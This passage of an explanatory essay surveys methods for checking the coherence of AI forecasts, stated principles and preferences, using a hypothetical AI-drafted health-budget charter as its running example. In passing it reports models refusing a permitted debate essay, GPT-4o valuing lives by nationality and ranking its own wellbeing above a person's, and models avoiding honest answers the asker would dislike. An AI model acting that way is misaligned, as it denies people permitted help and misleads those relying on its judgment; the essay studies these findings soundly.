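Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran the complete search that de Finetti's theorem makes possible. They tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. Each model was given 60 days of a stock's returns and then gave probabilities, in separate sessions, for 14 events. Each event was the next day's return falling in one of four ranges or in some combination of them. A program then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee.

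In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to the two combined. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the first two add up to only 0.7833. If a contract on each range pays a third of a dollar when correct, a bettor who buys the first two at the model's prices and sells the combined one makes about 1.1 cents whatever the outcome.

The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, which isn't surprising, since hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's share prices. Even so, the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency also distinguished far more models from each other, giving a statistically clear difference for 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

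Some of the models had training data that ran past the test period. A model that had memorized the outcomes would look both accurate and consistent, which could inflate the correlation. Memorization can't explain the consistency of GPT-OSS-120B, though, because OpenAI released that model before the period began.

Inconsistency also depended heavily on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on 95% of repeated questions, so its inconsistency wasn't mostly random. But irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase it tenfold, and even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% made a significant difference. Asking about all 14 events together reduced the inconsistency almost to zero. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge they haven't shown that the models would keep the same order if questioned in other ways. A consistency score therefore depends on both the model and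 the method of questioning, so reviewers who compare two systems need to question them identically.

### Scoring both on the same answers

Both studies have a weakness that Zhu and colleagues identified in earlier work on people. Andrews and Sarkar measured consistency and accuracy on the same answers, and Paleka and colleagues built their checks from the questions they scored. A random slip in an answer tends to worsen both scores, which can produce a correlation between consistency and accuracy even if the people or models with consistent views are no better informed than the rest.

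Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem in a study of 268 people, most of them experienced poker players. The participants estimated how often various three-card deals come up, and answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. The researchers compared each person's consistency on one group of questions with their accuracy on another. Of 90 comparisons, 68 showed a significant positive correlation and none showed a significant negative one.

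Earlier studies had found no link between consistency and accuracy. Doctors with more expertise gave more accurate estimates but not more consistent ones, and among professional economists the correlation was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that the link was there too, but was too weak for those studies to detect. They may be right, but a link that weak isn't much help in judging accuracy from consistency.

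### When the forecasts already obey the rules

*The best forecasters agree with themselves* is a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch of nine AI agents that each research a question for several minutes before answering. The questions come from the BTF-3 set. According to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, the set contains 1,907 real questions that have already resolved, and agents research them in a frozen copy of the internet so they can't look up what happened.

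FutureSearch found that frontier agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright, but it gives no failure rate. The finding fits poorly with the large gaps that Yuan and colleagues measured in GPT-5.1, though FutureSearch's agents are newer. If the finding is right, simple checks can no longer rank the best forecasters.

So FutureSearch looked for a subtler kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no law of probability, but together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is a 7 in 8 chance that it invades Austria, which is absurd. FutureSearch has a reviewing model read an agent's related forecasts, find such oddities and adjust the numbers until they are plausible together. It measures inconsistency by how far the reviewer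 moves the forecasts, in percentage points per question.

Of the nine agents, the one built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least adjustment (0.96 points) and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the measure's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.85. It clearly separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while Brier scores on 1,430 questions separated 22.

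The adjusted forecasts were also more accurate than the originals for all nine agents. The gains were tiny, between 0.0003 and 0.0031 on the Brier score, and only four were statistically significant. Most questions in the set have no related questions for comparison, as FutureSearch explains in *The shared world model behind every forecast*, so the reviewer left those forecasts unchanged. Among the forecasts it did change, the average gain was 0.0048.

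It isn't clear how much of this is due to consistency. The reviewer has to rely on Austria being an unlikely target, which is a fact about the world and not a rule of probability. So the distance it moves an agent's forecasts partly measures how much they differ from what the reviewer would have predicted. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents whose forecasts differ more from its own will tend to be less accurate, however well their forecasts fit together. FutureSearch could test this by having the same reviewer adjust each forecast without seeing the others, but it doesn't report such a comparison. FutureSearch sells forecasts that use this adjustment step, and several of the nine agents share an underlying model.

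A reviewing model could do the same for the health-budget charter, adjusting its verdicts until they fit a single moral view. But the reviewer would be using its own moral views, just as FutureSearch's reviewer uses what it knows about Austria. In forecasting, the outcomes showed that the adjustments were improvements.

### Where consistency and accuracy come apart

A model can also look consistent because it is overconfident. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen model on two-step questions. The model can't be more likely to answer the whole question correctly than to complete the second step when given the answer to the first. Its stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but its confidence as measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed broke the rule on 31%.

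The stated confidence was a much worse guide to whether the answers were right. It passed the first check because the model nearly always claimed to be almost certain, and numbers close to 1 rarely conflict with a rule of this kind. A different check exposed the problem by adding up the model's stated confidences in rival answers to the same question, which should have totaled 1 but were off by about 5 on average.

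Inconsistent forecasters can also be well calibrated. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, studied what inconsistency proves about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For example, in a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster might always correctly give rain a 0% or 100% chance, but always give dry weather a 50% chance. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet each day's two probabilities add up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%. Counting violations, or averaging their size, therefore doesn't measure how badly calibrated a forecaster is.

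Some patterns of inconsistency prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated, and Kato calculated a lower bound on the calibration error without using any outcomes. In tests of four prediction models on two datasets, seven of the eight combinations reached the final test, and their lower bounds ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. Kato writes that a bound of zero means "not refuted", never "calibrated".

The size of a guaranteed loss doesn't measure error either. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) covers models whose present forecast differs from the average forecast they expect to make after learning more. If $D$ is the largest gap between the probabilities the two forecasts give to any event, a bettor can guarantee a profit of at most $D/(1+D)$ of the initial wealth. With a gap of 0.25, that is a fifth, but such a loss doesn't imply that either forecast is inaccurate.

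### What carries over to values

The mathematical part of the argument may apply to values as well as forecasts. In *Bayesian Variations*, the philosopher Aron Vallinder (2018) asks whether people's confidence in moral claims, such as that utilitarianism is true, should also obey the probability axioms. He concludes that if moral claims are true or false, the arguments from betting and from accuracy work about as well for them as for factual claims. One objection is that nobody could settle a bet on a moral claim. Vallinder answers that nobody could settle a bet on how fast the universe will expand after all intelligent life has died, either, but someone could still imagine placing the bet just before God announces the answer.

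But those arguments show only that an inconsistent set of probabilities has a better consistent replacement, not which of two rival charters is closer to the truth. A reviewer would need something like the correlations above to judge that, and researchers could calculate those only because the questions resolved. Even the 2028 questions will have answers soon, but no one will ever observe whether the worst-off should have had priority, so nobody can measure the correlation for value proposals, even on a small sample.

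Using the correlation between consistency and accuracy from forecasting wouldn't solve this, because it ranged from 0.92 to −0.36 depending on the check and the questions. Researchers needed the outcomes to learn which checks were reliable. A reviewer who finds few contradictions in the charter can't tell whether that is like passing the conditional-probability check, which was strong evidence of accuracy, or like passing the negation check on the news questions, which was no evidence of it.

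FutureSearch's measure also depends on each forecast being reasonable by itself, since an agent that answered 50% to everything would be consistent but useless. Past results can show whether an agent's forecasts are reasonable. For the charter's verdicts, the reviewers would have to judge this themselves, and they need the consistency checks because they may not be able to make that judgment.

The charter contains some ordinary forecasts, such as how many years of life a new drug will add for a typical patient. Reviewers can test these for consistency now and compare them with hospital records later.

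## Finding contradictions among stated principles

Reviewers cannot use outcomes to tell whether the charter's principles are right, but they can check whether anyone could follow all of them at once. In the classic procedure, they translate each principle into a formal statement, add the facts of a case, and check whether the result includes duties that nobody could fulfil together.

### The charter in symbols

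The notation comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties. It starts from obligation and writes $O\,p$ for "it is obligatory that $p$". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) derives prohibition and permission from this. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory ($O\,\neg p$, where $\neg$ means "not"), and permitted if its opposite isn't obligatory ($\neg O\,\neg p$). The standard system also assumes that duties never conflict, so if something is obligatory, its opposite isn't:

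$$O\,p \rightarrow \neg O\,\neg p$$

Suppose a hospital has one course of a treatment and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life, while patient B would gain only 10 because of a disability. The charter's first principle is that every life-year counts equally. To decide between the patients, the reviewer has to add that the hospital should gain as many life-years as it can, which is presumably the principle's purpose. The treatment then goes to patient A, but the third principle forbids refusing anyone treatment because of a disability.

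Let $a$ stand for "the hospital treats patient A because she would gain more years", and $r$ for "the hospital refuses patient B because of his disability". The box $\Box$ means "necessarily, given the facts".

1. $O\,a$ (from the first principle and the two patients' gains)
2. $\Box(a \rightarrow r)$ (there is only one treatment, and the disability is why patient B would gain less)
3. $O\,r$ (from lines 1 and 2, because whatever a duty necessarily involves is also a duty)
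4. $O\,\neg r$ (from the third principle)
5. $\neg O\,\neg r$ (from line 3, because duties never conflict)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the charter fails.

The system that drafted the principles could object to line 2 by saying that the hospital refuses patient B because he would gain fewer years, and that his disability is only the cause of that. If the third principle only stops hospitals from citing disability itself, line 2 is false and the contradiction disappears. But the principle would then lose much of its protective effect, since a hospital could keep refusing disabled patients whose disabilities meant they would gain fewer years. If the principle also covers whatever follows from a disability, the contradiction remains. The wording fits both readings, so the minister should ask which one the system meant.

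The result also depends on how $a$ is translated. If $a$ meant only "the hospital treats patient A", line 2 would again be false, because the hospital could toss a coin and patient A could win the treatment without anyone refusing patient B over his disability. In theory this check is purely formal, but the reviewer has to interpret the principles before running it.

The logic can also cause false alarms. Line 3 relies on a rule that many logicians dispute. By the same rule, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which seems absurd. And in the standard system, a single pair of conflicting duties implies that everything is obligatory, so a program that kept going after line 5 could prove that the charter requires the hospital to do anything at all. Logicians have built systems that tolerate conflicts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the main ones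 also block some good inferences.

### Contradictions, conflicts and dilemmas

The charter's failure is less serious than the derivation makes it look. The philosopher Ruth Marcus, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The charter is consistent by this definition because, in a world with enough treatment for everyone, the hospital would never have to refuse patient B. A charter that told hospitals always to fund a drug and never to fund it would be inconsistent, because hospitals couldn't obey both rules in any world.

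This doesn't help the minister, who needs a charter because there isn't enough money. The encyclopedia makes the same point about defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and also be candid with the court. Those duties would be compatible if clients never committed perjury, but some do.

A priority rule or an exception can resolve many conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to return the weapon. The charter could likewise state that its third principle overrides the first. It could also make an exception, such as letting life-years decide whenever the gap is more than 15 years. A reviewer who finds a conflict should therefore search the rest of the document for such clauses before reporting it.

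Priority rules are easy to add, which weakens the check. The proposal would also pass if it ranked the first principle above the third, but disabled patients would then lose out. A fixed ranking may also be wrong whichever principle comes first. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that preventing harm doesn't always outweigh keeping a promise, since the harm may be slight and the promise important. Similarly, if the third principle always comes first, the hospital couldn't prefer patient A even if she would gain 20 years and patient B, because of his disability, only a week.

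In a true moral dilemma, someone has two duties and can fulfil either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. Ranking principles can't help her choose, because her duty to each child comes from the same principle.

Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist. One argument against them is that if Sophie must save each child, she must save both, but she can't, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist usually say that her duty is only to save one child or the other. That seems right when a hospital has one treatment and two identical patients, since few people would say that the hospital does wrong whomever it treats. The charter should then say how to choose,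 perhaps by drawing lots.

A charter can also fail by being too vague to give any instruction. A search for contradictions won't detect this, because vague principles, like evasive answers, rarely contradict each other.

### What translation did to a 78% contradiction rate

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried the translation method on language models' moral answers and reported contradiction rates of up to 78%. They used four scenarios:

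- lying to a mother with late-stage dementia about her husband's death
- dividing a library budget between busy branches and small ones
- choosing between a palliative care wing for children and a screening clinic for adults
- dismissing a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules

For each scenario, they wrote three prompts reflecting each of three ethical schools: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (outcomes) and virtue ethics (character). They gave the 36 prompts to three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. AI agents based on Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for necessity, possibility and duty. The researchers then compared each model's three answers for the same scenario and school, two at a time.

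The 78% figure represents seven contradictory pairs out of nine, all from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts. Across all scenarios and schools, the paper's tables add up to 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

Even the seven contradictory pairs are doubtful, because three of them come from Llama's answers about what the morality of the lie depends on. One answer listed "the motivations and consequences", and the other two gave somewhat different lists. These lists are compatible in ordinary English, since a decision can depend on many things. But the translation turned "depends on" into "if and only if", so each list became a complete definition of a morally correct choice, and the three definitions contradict one another. Without those three pairs, the contradiction rate for this scenario falls from 78% to 44%.

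Two more pairs are from GPT-OSS. It wrote in two answers that strict duty-based ethics requires telling the truth, and in a third that Kant's ethics can permit a lie to someone who has lost the capacity to understand. The third answer is inconsistent with the other two about what Kant's theory implies, but all three defended the lie. The last two pairs are from Mistral, and one of them depends on the difference between calling respect for the mother's right to the truth "essential" and saying that telling her "may be seen as an ethical duty". None of the seven pairs has one answer that approves of the lie and another that condemns it.

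The translation also missed a clear reversal. In the library scenario, again with deontological prompts, one of Llama's answers called favouring the busy branches more defensible than an even split. Another said that expanding only the busy branches could be seen as systemic discrimination, and recommended the even split. The paper records no contradictions for Llama in this scenario, apparently because the translation used different symbols for the two recommendations. The method therefore flagged differences in wording as contradictions but missed a change of verdict, which a minister would care about most.

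The prompts also differed in more than wording. One dementia prompt describes the lie as breaking a universal duty and includes the question "Is this morally correct?" Another includes the same question about telling the truth. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may contain unintended cues and that translation may lose nuance.

All three models are also tiny by current standards, so their rates are weak evidence about the systems that might one day draft a charter. Size doesn't explain the differences among the three, since Mistral, the smallest, had only 4 contradictory pairs, while GPT-OSS had 5 and Llama had 10. Mistral's count may be low partly because it tends to conclude that the matter depends on one's values.

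### Searching AI developers' rulebooks

Some AI developers publish long documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Like the charter, the Model Spec has general principles, exceptions and worked examples, although it is meant for a model to follow rather than for a society to adopt. Researchers have looked for conflicts in it in two ways.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions among stated principles indirectly, through models' behaviour. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured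 each value. The answers diverged sharply on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and used the majority verdict. All five answers failed on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of requests where the five models strongly disagreed. The rate rose with disagreement, from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. In some of these cases, refusing a request broke the rule to assume good intentions, and helping broke the rules on safety.

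This is suggestive, but the judges agreed only moderately (a score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. The models may also have broken a rule they could have followed. For instance, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec lets models present any side of a debate.

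Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for contradictions in the text of the specifications rather than in models' behaviour. They argue that behaviour can falsely suggest a conflict, and can also hide a real one if every model resolves it in the same way. They did not translate the rules into logic, because doing so tends to blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must" and to lose exceptions.

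The VeriSpec method split the Model Spec into 405 rules in plain English, each with the situation it applies to and what it requires. Checking every pair would have meant more than 80,000 comparisons, so the method sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. Each group contained only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already specifies which level takes precedence in a conflict. Claude Opus 5 then examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, and show that no response could satisfy both, even after accounting for the document's exceptions and examples. Two people checked every report.

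The researchers compared this with simpler methods that used the same model:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |
| Same groups, but without the three-part proof | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by section of the document | 8 | 1 |
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |

For most of the false reports, the document contained something that resolved the conflict. Requiring a proof removed nearly all of these reports. The whole VeriSpec run cost about $56. A reviewer who pasted the charter into a chatbot and asked for contradictions would probably get a list of false ones.

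One confirmed conflict arises when a user asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs. A second conflict arises when a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into a program. One rule forbids adding comments, while another requires the model to point out false premises. Neither conflict is a contradiction in Marcus's sense. OpenAI could fix both by adding a sentence that specifies which rule takes priority. Its staff have begun discussing the findings.

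A third confirmed case is less convincing. A parent who has put a child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits the model to be polite to avoid making worries about self-image worse, and another forbids flattery. The model can comply with both rules because it doesn't have to use the permission. The case therefore shouldn't count under Xie and colleagues' definition, which requires that no response satisfy both rules. In deontic logic, however, the rules contradict each other if they permit and forbid the same reply.

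Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed. It checks rules in pairs, so it could miss a conflict among three or more rules when any two of them are compatible. Some of the hardest inconsistencies in ethics have that form.

### When every answer has a cost

The best-known examples come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The charter would face this problem as soon as someone asked whether its budget should pay for fertility treatment, and whether the life of a child who would otherwise never have existed counts as life-years gained.

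The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a puzzle called the mere addition paradox. Suppose a number can measure how good a life is, with anything above zero worth living, and compare three populations:

- A has 100 people at welfare 10.
- A+ has the same 100 people at 10, and another 100 at 4.
- B has 200 people at 8.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, because the original people are just as well off and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, higher total welfare (1,600 against 1,400), a higher average (8 against 7) and no inequality. It follows that B is better than A. But many people think A is better, because everyone in it has a better life than anyone in B.

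The argument can be repeated until it reaches a conclusion that seems harder to accept than B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth, so after 20 rounds there are about 105 million people with a welfare of about 0.12. By the same reasoning, this population is better than the original 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, there is a better one consisting of an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

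Any two of these judgments are compatible, but holding all of them leads to a contradiction. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes the paradox in a deontic logic that a computer can check. This can confirm the contradiction but not identify which judgment is mistaken, and every way of resolving it has drawbacks.

Ranking populations by total welfare means accepting that B is better than A, and eventually accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking them by average welfare puts A first, because the averages are 10 for A, 7 for A+ and 8 for B. But A+ ranks below A merely because it has more people with good lives. Worse, adding ten people at −15 to A would leave the average at about 7.7, so ranking by average puts adding ten people in misery above adding 100 people with good lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

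The average view doesn't even fully avoid results like the repugnant conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) points out that they return when many other people already exist. If a million people already exist at welfare 0, adding 2,000 people at welfare 1 raises the average about twice as much as adding 100 people at welfare 10.

Someone could instead deny that B is better than A+, and so prefer a population with less total welfare, lower average welfare and more inequality. The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested giving up the assumption that "better than" is transitive. B could then be better than A+, and A+ no worse than A, without B being better than A. Or a proposal could decline to rank A against A+. That blocks the argument, because "not worse" then no longer implies "at least as good". But a ministry that had to choose between A and A+ would get no answer.

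The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that a cleverer theory can't solve this problem. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) reports his result that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six objectionable conclusions. These include the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and a preference, like the one for A+ over B, for less welfare and more inequality. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes another version of the theorem, in which five plausible conditions can't all hold, and Arrhenius's remark that such cases seriously challenge the existence of a satisfactory moral theory.

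Economists and philosophers are still looking for the least bad option. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proposes a way to avoid these two conclusions while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. If Arrhenius is right, a complete ranking that avoids both must imply one of the other four.

A failed check in this area is therefore weak evidence against the system that wrote the proposal. The judgments most thoughtful people make about pairs of populations are inconsistent with one another, so a system that made the same judgments would also fail. A complete proposal that passes must reject at least one plausible judgment, and it may not mention this. The minister should ask which judgment it rejects and why, and then decide whether the reason is good enough.

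## Testing preferences and trade-offs for coherence

Each of the charter's verdicts ranks one treatment above another, so it is a preference. Reviewers can test whether these preferences fit together without translating them into logic. Economists and decision theorists worked out decades ago which patterns of choice could come from someone pursuing a single objective.

### Transitivity, completeness and the money pump

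A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they rank X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, they also rank X at least as high as Z. Preferences are complete if, for every two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. When preferences over a list of options meet both conditions, a reviewer can give each option a number, called its utility, so that a preferred option always has the higher number.

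The most obvious violation of coherence is a cycle of preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955, in which a professor can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries are close, but she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post. She then pays $20 to move to the associate post and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She preferred each new job to the one she gave up, but she is back where she started with $60 less. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

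Someone who knew the whole scheme in advance could refuse the first swap. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the simple version not very convincing, and constructs others that work even against people who plan ahead. But a ministry has a more basic reason to avoid cycles. If all three options are available at once, the charter ranks another option above whichever one the ministry picks, so the charter gives no answer.

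Cycles can come from rules that look fair. Gustafsson mentions the rule of comparing options on three criteria and preferring whichever does better on at least two. Suppose the drafting system applies this rule to three programmes, with one criterion for each of the charter's principles:

| Programme | Life-years gained | Help for the worst-off | Access for disabled patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke unit | Best | Middle | Worst |
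| Dialysis | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Home care | Middle | Worst | Best |

Dialysis beats the stroke unit on access and help for the worst-off. Home care beats dialysis on life-years and access. The stroke unit beats home care on life-years and help for the worst-off, which completes the cycle. Each verdict can be reasonably defended, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would probably approve all three.

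### Afriat's theorem

Verdicts on pairs leave out prices, but a health ministry mostly makes trade-offs within a budget. Andrews proposes using representation theorems to test AI systems on such trade-offs. A representation theorem is a proof that choices obey certain axioms if and only if they can be described as pursuing a single objective. De Finetti's theorem about betting odds does this for probabilities, and the economist S. N. Afriat's 1967 theorem does it for spending.

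Suppose reviewers give the drafting system two hypothetical budgets of 10 million each, to divide between drug courses and operations. Under the first, a thousand drug courses cost 2 million and a thousand operations cost 1 million. The system buys 4,000 courses and 2,000 operations, or (4, 2) for short. The second budget reverses the prices, and the system buys (2, 4). Both choices use up the money:

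$$2 \times 4 + 1 \times 2 = 10 \qquad\qquad 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 = 10$$

But under the first budget, (2, 4) would have cost only $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 4 = 8$, with 2 million left over for more treatment. The system chose (4, 2) instead, which showed that it ranks (4, 2) higher. Under the second budget, (4, 2) would have cost 8, but the system chose (2, 4). Both times it bought more of whatever was more expensive, and no single objective can explain both choices if more treatment is always better than less.

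Economists say that a chosen bundle is "revealed preferred" to every other bundle the buyer could have afforded. If A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is also revealed preferred to C. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if A is revealed preferred to B, the buyer must never choose B when A would have cost less.

By Afriat's theorem, a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every one of them the best affordable option. The theorem also provides a way to check. Let $x_t$ be the bundle chosen under budget $t$ and $p_t$ the prices. The choices pass if and only if a computer can find numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of budgets,

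$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

In the example, the first budget requires $u_2 - u_1 \le \lambda_1(8 - 10)$, so $u_2$ must be smaller than $u_1$. The second requires $u_1 - u_2 \le \lambda_2(8-10)$, so $u_1$ must be smaller than $u_2$, and no numbers satisfy both conditions.

A plain pass or fail isn't always informative, because most people fail. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports that rich data on individuals' choices almost always contain at least some violations. Economists therefore use Afriat's efficiency index, which is the largest number $e$ such that multiplying the budgets by $e$ removes all violations. In this example, the first choice then counts as evidence against (2, 4) only if (2, 4) costs no more than $10e$. At $e = 0.9$ the limit is 9, which still covers the cost of 8, so the contradiction remains. At $e = 0.8$ the limit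 equals the cost, and GARP allows ties, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8.

Researchers disagree about whether the score means that the system wasted a fifth of its budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions this interpretation and shows that a person with less stable preferences than another can still get the better score. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, defend a version of it, in which the index reflects how much more a buyer spends than she needs to reach her goals. Either way, reviewers comparing two drafting systems shouldn't make much of the difference between 0.93 and 0.95.

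### What a pass on Afriat's test rules out

According to Andrews, if a model's choices pass Afriat's test, no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational. Andrews makes the same claim for de Finetti's test. Once a utility function explains every recorded choice, the choices will also pass any other test of whether they could come from pursuing one objective. The pairwise search for conflicts in the Model Spec had no such guarantee, whereas GARP covers chains of choices of any length.

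The guarantee fully covers one kind of error and no others. A charter that spent the whole budget on cosmetic surgery, whatever the prices, would get a perfect score. The guarantee also covers only the choices the reviewers recorded, so a pass on an easy set of questions is nearly worthless. For example, if one budget can buy everything the other can and more, no pair of choices that use up both budgets can violate GARP. A violation is possible only if each budget can buy something the other can't.

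The best-known result comes from a 2023 study, cited by Andrews, in which Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. However, each task involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews accepts that the study could have detected violations, but expects richer tests to be harder to pass. Such tests are feasible because models, unlike human volunteers, can answer thousands of budget questions without getting tired.

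The index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if the contradiction depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random removes this problem with probability one, as long as the system uses up each budget and decides each one separately. He also recommends giving the model one fixed role throughout a test, citing Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

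### Larger models and coherent preferences

The most discussed evidence on AI preferences comes from simpler questions without prices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked for only "A" or "B", and repeated each question with the order swapped. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a bell curve rather than a single number because models don't always give the same answer. The overlap between two curves gave the probability of choosing one outcome over the other.

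These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. Preferences settled by coin flips would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns among three options are cycles. A rate of 1% is therefore impressive, but it wouldn't be good enough for a charter. A ranking of 300 treatments contains about 4.5 million sets of three, so a 1% rate would mean about 45,000 cycles.

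The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of these utilities were objectionable, though a model could hold them without any cycles in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

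However, the same method could catch a charter that departs from its own principles. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o might have denied valuing one country's people more if asked outright, and the ratio appeared only in its trade-offs. The charter's first principle is that every life-year counts equally. Reviewers could ask the drafting system to choose between, say, 100 life-years for city patients and 130 for rural ones, vary the numbers, and work out the exchange rate. If rural patients aren't worse off in a way that the second principle covers, any rate other than one to one would contradict a principle that the system itself proposed.

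Later studies have partly confirmed the link with capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and other providers, and had each model carry out the task it chose. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models. Some of the preferences would be awkward in an adviser. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

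Coherent answers on a questionnaire needn't guide anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving lives in various countries or enacting various policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, and the models' choices passed checks for transitivity. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since what they wrote after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. This matters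 if the system that drafts the charter will also administer it, because a coherent set of verdicts doesn't show that the system will work towards them.

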